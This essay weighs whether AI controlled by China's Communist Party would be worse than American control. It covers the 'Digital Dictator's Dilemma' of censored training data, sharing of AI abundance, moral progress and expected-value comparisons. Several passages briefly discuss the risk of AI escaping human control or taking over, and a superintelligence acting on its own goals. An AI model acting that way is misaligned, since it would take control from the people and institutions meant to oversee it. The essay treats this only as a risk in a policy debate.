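Farrell and colleagues argue that AI could make a dictatorship's mistakes worse. A dictatorship suppresses much of the feedback that voters and newspapers give a democracy, and relies on numbers that officials have reason to falsify. If it trains AI on those numbers, the AI learns the distortions. For example, if police train a system on past arrests to find dissidents, it directs them to the groups they already suspect. They then arrest more people from those groups, which seems to confirm the suspicion. In a democracy, people from those groups can at least complain publicly.

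Xi credited big data and AI with part of the success of his campaign against rural poverty, but he later acknowledged that some officials had moved villagers into city apartments to improve the figures.

Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student in San Diego, tested part of this argument. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes how Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese site Weibo with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. People who fear punishment avoid saying what they think, so their posts rarely contain the language that an AI trained on them is supposed to catch. Adding more posts of the same kind barely improved accuracy, but adding posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, where the Party could not censor them, improved it significantly. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost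 autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes Yang's name for the problem, the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

If Yang is right, the Party's censors benefit from free speech abroad, and the Party would lose that benefit if it silenced the whole world. A commenter on Farrell's post compared this to an old joke in which the Soviets conquer the world but keep Finland capitalist to find out what things cost.

Yang's experiment was about opinions, which people can hide. A harvest is much harder to hide from satellites, so Delaney is probably right that AI would prevent a famine caused by reports of grain that didn't exist. Transformative AI would also be far more capable than the systems Farrell and colleagues discuss, which mostly find patterns in old data. It could run its own surveys and trials, and detect implausible figures from a county.

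Better measurement would not correct a bad goal. Farrell and colleagues note that a leader's ideology shapes what a system tries to achieve and how it interprets the results. An AI ordered to keep infections at zero might have run the 2022 lockdowns very well. If copies of one AI ran every province, as Wei Dai expects, a mistake in its instructions would affect all of them at once, and no province would differ enough to reveal it.

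### Whether a communist party would share abundance

Joseph Chu, another commenter on Delaney's post, thinks the best argument for a Party-controlled future is that the Party is still nominally communist. If machines could produce plenty for everyone, it might share the proceeds fairly equally. He fears that American capitalism could turn into "techno-feudalism", in which the owners of AI companies would own everything and everyone else would live on a basic income that the owners could withdraw. He admits that the Party might keep the gains for itself, which would be techno-feudalism under state ownership.

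The Party's name is weak evidence of what it would do, since it called itself communist throughout the decades when income inequality rose steeply. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* adds that in downturns Xi has preferred to subsidise strategic industries rather than help households buy more, which fits his dislike of "welfarism". The commenter still believes that Xi sincerely wants ordinary people to live better.

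Amodei points out that ordinary people have political influence partly because the economy cannot run without them. He is writing about democracies, but losing that influence would hurt Chinese workers even more, since they have no vote to protect them. Delaney raises the same worry in his reply to Chu. He thinks the Party would probably still care enough about its people to support them once they were no longer useful, but he would be more surprised to see severe deprivation in the United States than in China.

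Basic support would cost little if AI made China five times richer, which would take about 9 to 17 years at the 10 to 20 percent annual growth that Amodei thinks possible. Another commenter on Delaney's post cites experiments in which people who receive money often share some with a stranger, and argues that almost anyone would give away a small part of an enormous fortune. Unlike Party leaders, the people in those experiments had not spent decades competing for power in a Leninist party, but even selfish leaders might give away a small part to avoid unrest or embarrassment.

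Delaney's forecast of fairly high average welfare is plausible. A commenter cites World Happiness Report figures in which people in China rate their lives at 5.9 out of 10, close to Malaysia and South Korea but well below Taiwan at 6.7. But these ratings come from an economy that still needs its workers. If everyone lived on state payments, the Party could punish critics by cutting off their families' income, which would be much cheaper than imprisoning them.

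### Whether the Party would stop a dangerous AI

Some people who fear AI that escapes human control see an advantage in the Party's obsession with power. The Party doesn't tolerate independent churches or trade unions, so it is unlikely to tolerate AI that acts independently. It might therefore stop a dangerous project sooner than an American government that was reluctant to interfere with private companies. Chu cites Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI. After a trip to China, Hinton said that he had met a Politburo member who took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously, and that he thought China more likely than the United States to act on it.

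Ding Xuexiang's call for brakes on AI and the rules that slow layoffs support the same conclusion. Beijing has also been willing to accept slower progress to serve other goals. In early 2026 it held back purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, which Washington had just cleared for sale to China, because it wanted companies to use Chinese chips.

Delaney thinks a Chinese lead would make an AI takeover more likely overall. Most research on the danger has come from Western countries, and he believes far fewer people in China understand it deeply. A Chinese lead would probably also be narrow, since China is behind now, and a narrow lead leaves little time for safety work. He accepts that state control might reduce racing between Chinese companies, but thinks the effect would be small.

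A commenter in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argues that secrecy would make the world less likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions at Chinese laboratories, and cites the suppression of information about COVID-19 as a precedent. Another replies that the leading laboratories publish little in any country. But an American engineer who sees something alarming can go to a newspaper, while a Chinese engineer would have to report it to superiors who might not want to know.

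Greater caution would make the Party more likely to end up with aligned AI, but would not lead it to use that AI more kindly.

### The cost of one permanent doctrine

Delaney's main objection to a Party-run future is that it would stop moral progress. In recent centuries, many societies have come to care more about peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. He thinks most of these changes began in the West, in societies where people could defend strange ideas. The best possible future may depend on moral ideas that nobody has had yet. If a few leaders control which ideas people may discuss, life could stay comfortable forever and still be far worse than it could have been. Delaney blames the political system rather than Chinese culture, and notes that Taiwan shares much of that culture but is liberal and pluralistic.

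Delaney's historical argument is thin, as he partly admits. He has no special expertise on China and says his claim that Western moral philosophy is stronger is based on "vibes". Chu points to Mohism, an ancient Chinese school that judged actions by their consequences and stressed human equality about two thousand years before English utilitarians did. Delaney himself mentions that the Soviet Union was ahead of Western countries in some aspects of women's equality.

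His argument depends only on the weaker and much more plausible claim that people find moral errors faster when they can criticise the official view. Document No. 9 told officials to resist such criticism.

Another commenter, titotal, complains that Delaney treats the Party's present values as permanent, though its leaders' worldview has changed several times in a century. Titotal suggests that AI might change it again, for example by giving people more time to think about ethics. Delaney answers that leaders could use AI to lock in their values, so those values would change only if the leaders wanted them to.

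Delaney is less persuasive about minorities. He argues that their persecution would matter little to the total value of a future with trillions of people, because most of those people would be culturally Han. One reason he gives is that the Party might already have assimilated the minorities by force. This reasoning implies that erasing a culture matters less the more completely the Party does it. Delaney says that anyone who values diversity, democracy or rights for their own sake would find the future he describes considerably worse.

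Wei Dai accepts much of this but still leans slightly the other way, despite his family's history with the Party. He argues that Western societies tolerate good ideas but also terrible ones, such as the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment. If small groups could take powerful AI into space and live by their own rules, some might act on such beliefs. He is torn and considers both futures incredibly risky.

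How the two views compare depends on the chances of extreme outcomes. Suppose an excellent future is worth 100, a decent one 10 and a horrific one −100. If a free and varied civilisation has a 20 percent chance of an excellent future and a 20 percent chance of a horrific one, and a decent future otherwise, its expected value is 6. A Party-run civilisation with a 2 percent chance of an excellent future and a 5 percent chance of a horrific one has an expected value of 6.3. If the free civilisation's chance of a horrific future is only 10 percent, its expected value rises to 17. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so this reasoning can support little more than a slight preference in either direction.

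In a survey relevant to Wei Dai's example, David Althaus and Clare Harris asked people in several countries whether they would create a system that made people who deserve it suffer unbearable pain forever. Among the 1,084 respondents who passed quality checks, about 16 to 19 percent of those in China consistently endorsed such ideas, compared with 10 to 14 percent in the United States. Wei Dai suspected that the Chinese respondents had answered less carefully. Harris replied that random answers would rarely have counted as consistent endorsement, which required several matching choices. The result weakens the claim that cruelty of this kind is mainly a Western danger. But it is weak evidence about the views of China's leaders, which would matter far more than the public's under the Party.

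A Party-run future could also be horrific. Its economy might run on digital minds that can suffer, and if official doctrine classed them as tools, nobody would be free to dispute it.

### Whether American control would be better

Amodei does not fully trust democracies with this power either, and ranks those that lead in AI second on his list of dangers. Democracies have safeguards against using their armies and intelligence agencies on their own citizens, but he fears that AI could bypass these safeguards because so few people are needed to operate it. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright, and wants to avoid leaving control of autonomous weapons to too few people. He also lists AI companies as a danger because they could use their products to manipulate millions of customers.

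He also has a commercial interest in the argument. He wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. This is a reason to check his claims against other evidence, which is plentiful for surveillance in Xinjiang.

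Some sceptics see little difference between the Chinese and US governments as controllers of AI. One commenter in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argues that superintelligence would be so powerful that the differences between human political systems would become trivial. That might be true if the AI acted on its own goals, but if it were aligned, who controlled it and who could replace that controller would matter more than ever.

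Other sceptics doubt that American democracy would survive. Kevin Xia asks Delaney whether the United States can remain a liberal democracy once it has AGI, given existing worries about democratic erosion. Wei Dai thinks the Western model may not last in any country after AGI. Delaney agrees that the danger is real and that AI could increase it, but he considers a risk of dictatorship better than an existing dictatorship.

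His answer holds as long as American institutions keep working during the transition. Courts, newspapers and opposition parties could expose a president or a company that tried to seize control, and the attempt would need to succeed quickly. In China, no such institutions constrain the leader. This difference matters less if one American company or agency secretly gains a decisive lead, because its leaders could act before anyone could object. It also matters less to foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections or rely on the American constitution to protect them.

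People who are confident that American control would be better need not support a race to secure it. A commenter called Arepo suggests that Chinese rule could be worse for people's welfare than rule by most liberal democracies, but that the tension created by trying to prevent a Chinese victory could do even more harm. Delaney's own analysis of war gives this some support. He argues that war becomes more likely than in ordinary rivalries if either country expects the other to gain a decisive advantage, because neither can credibly promise not to use that advantage later.
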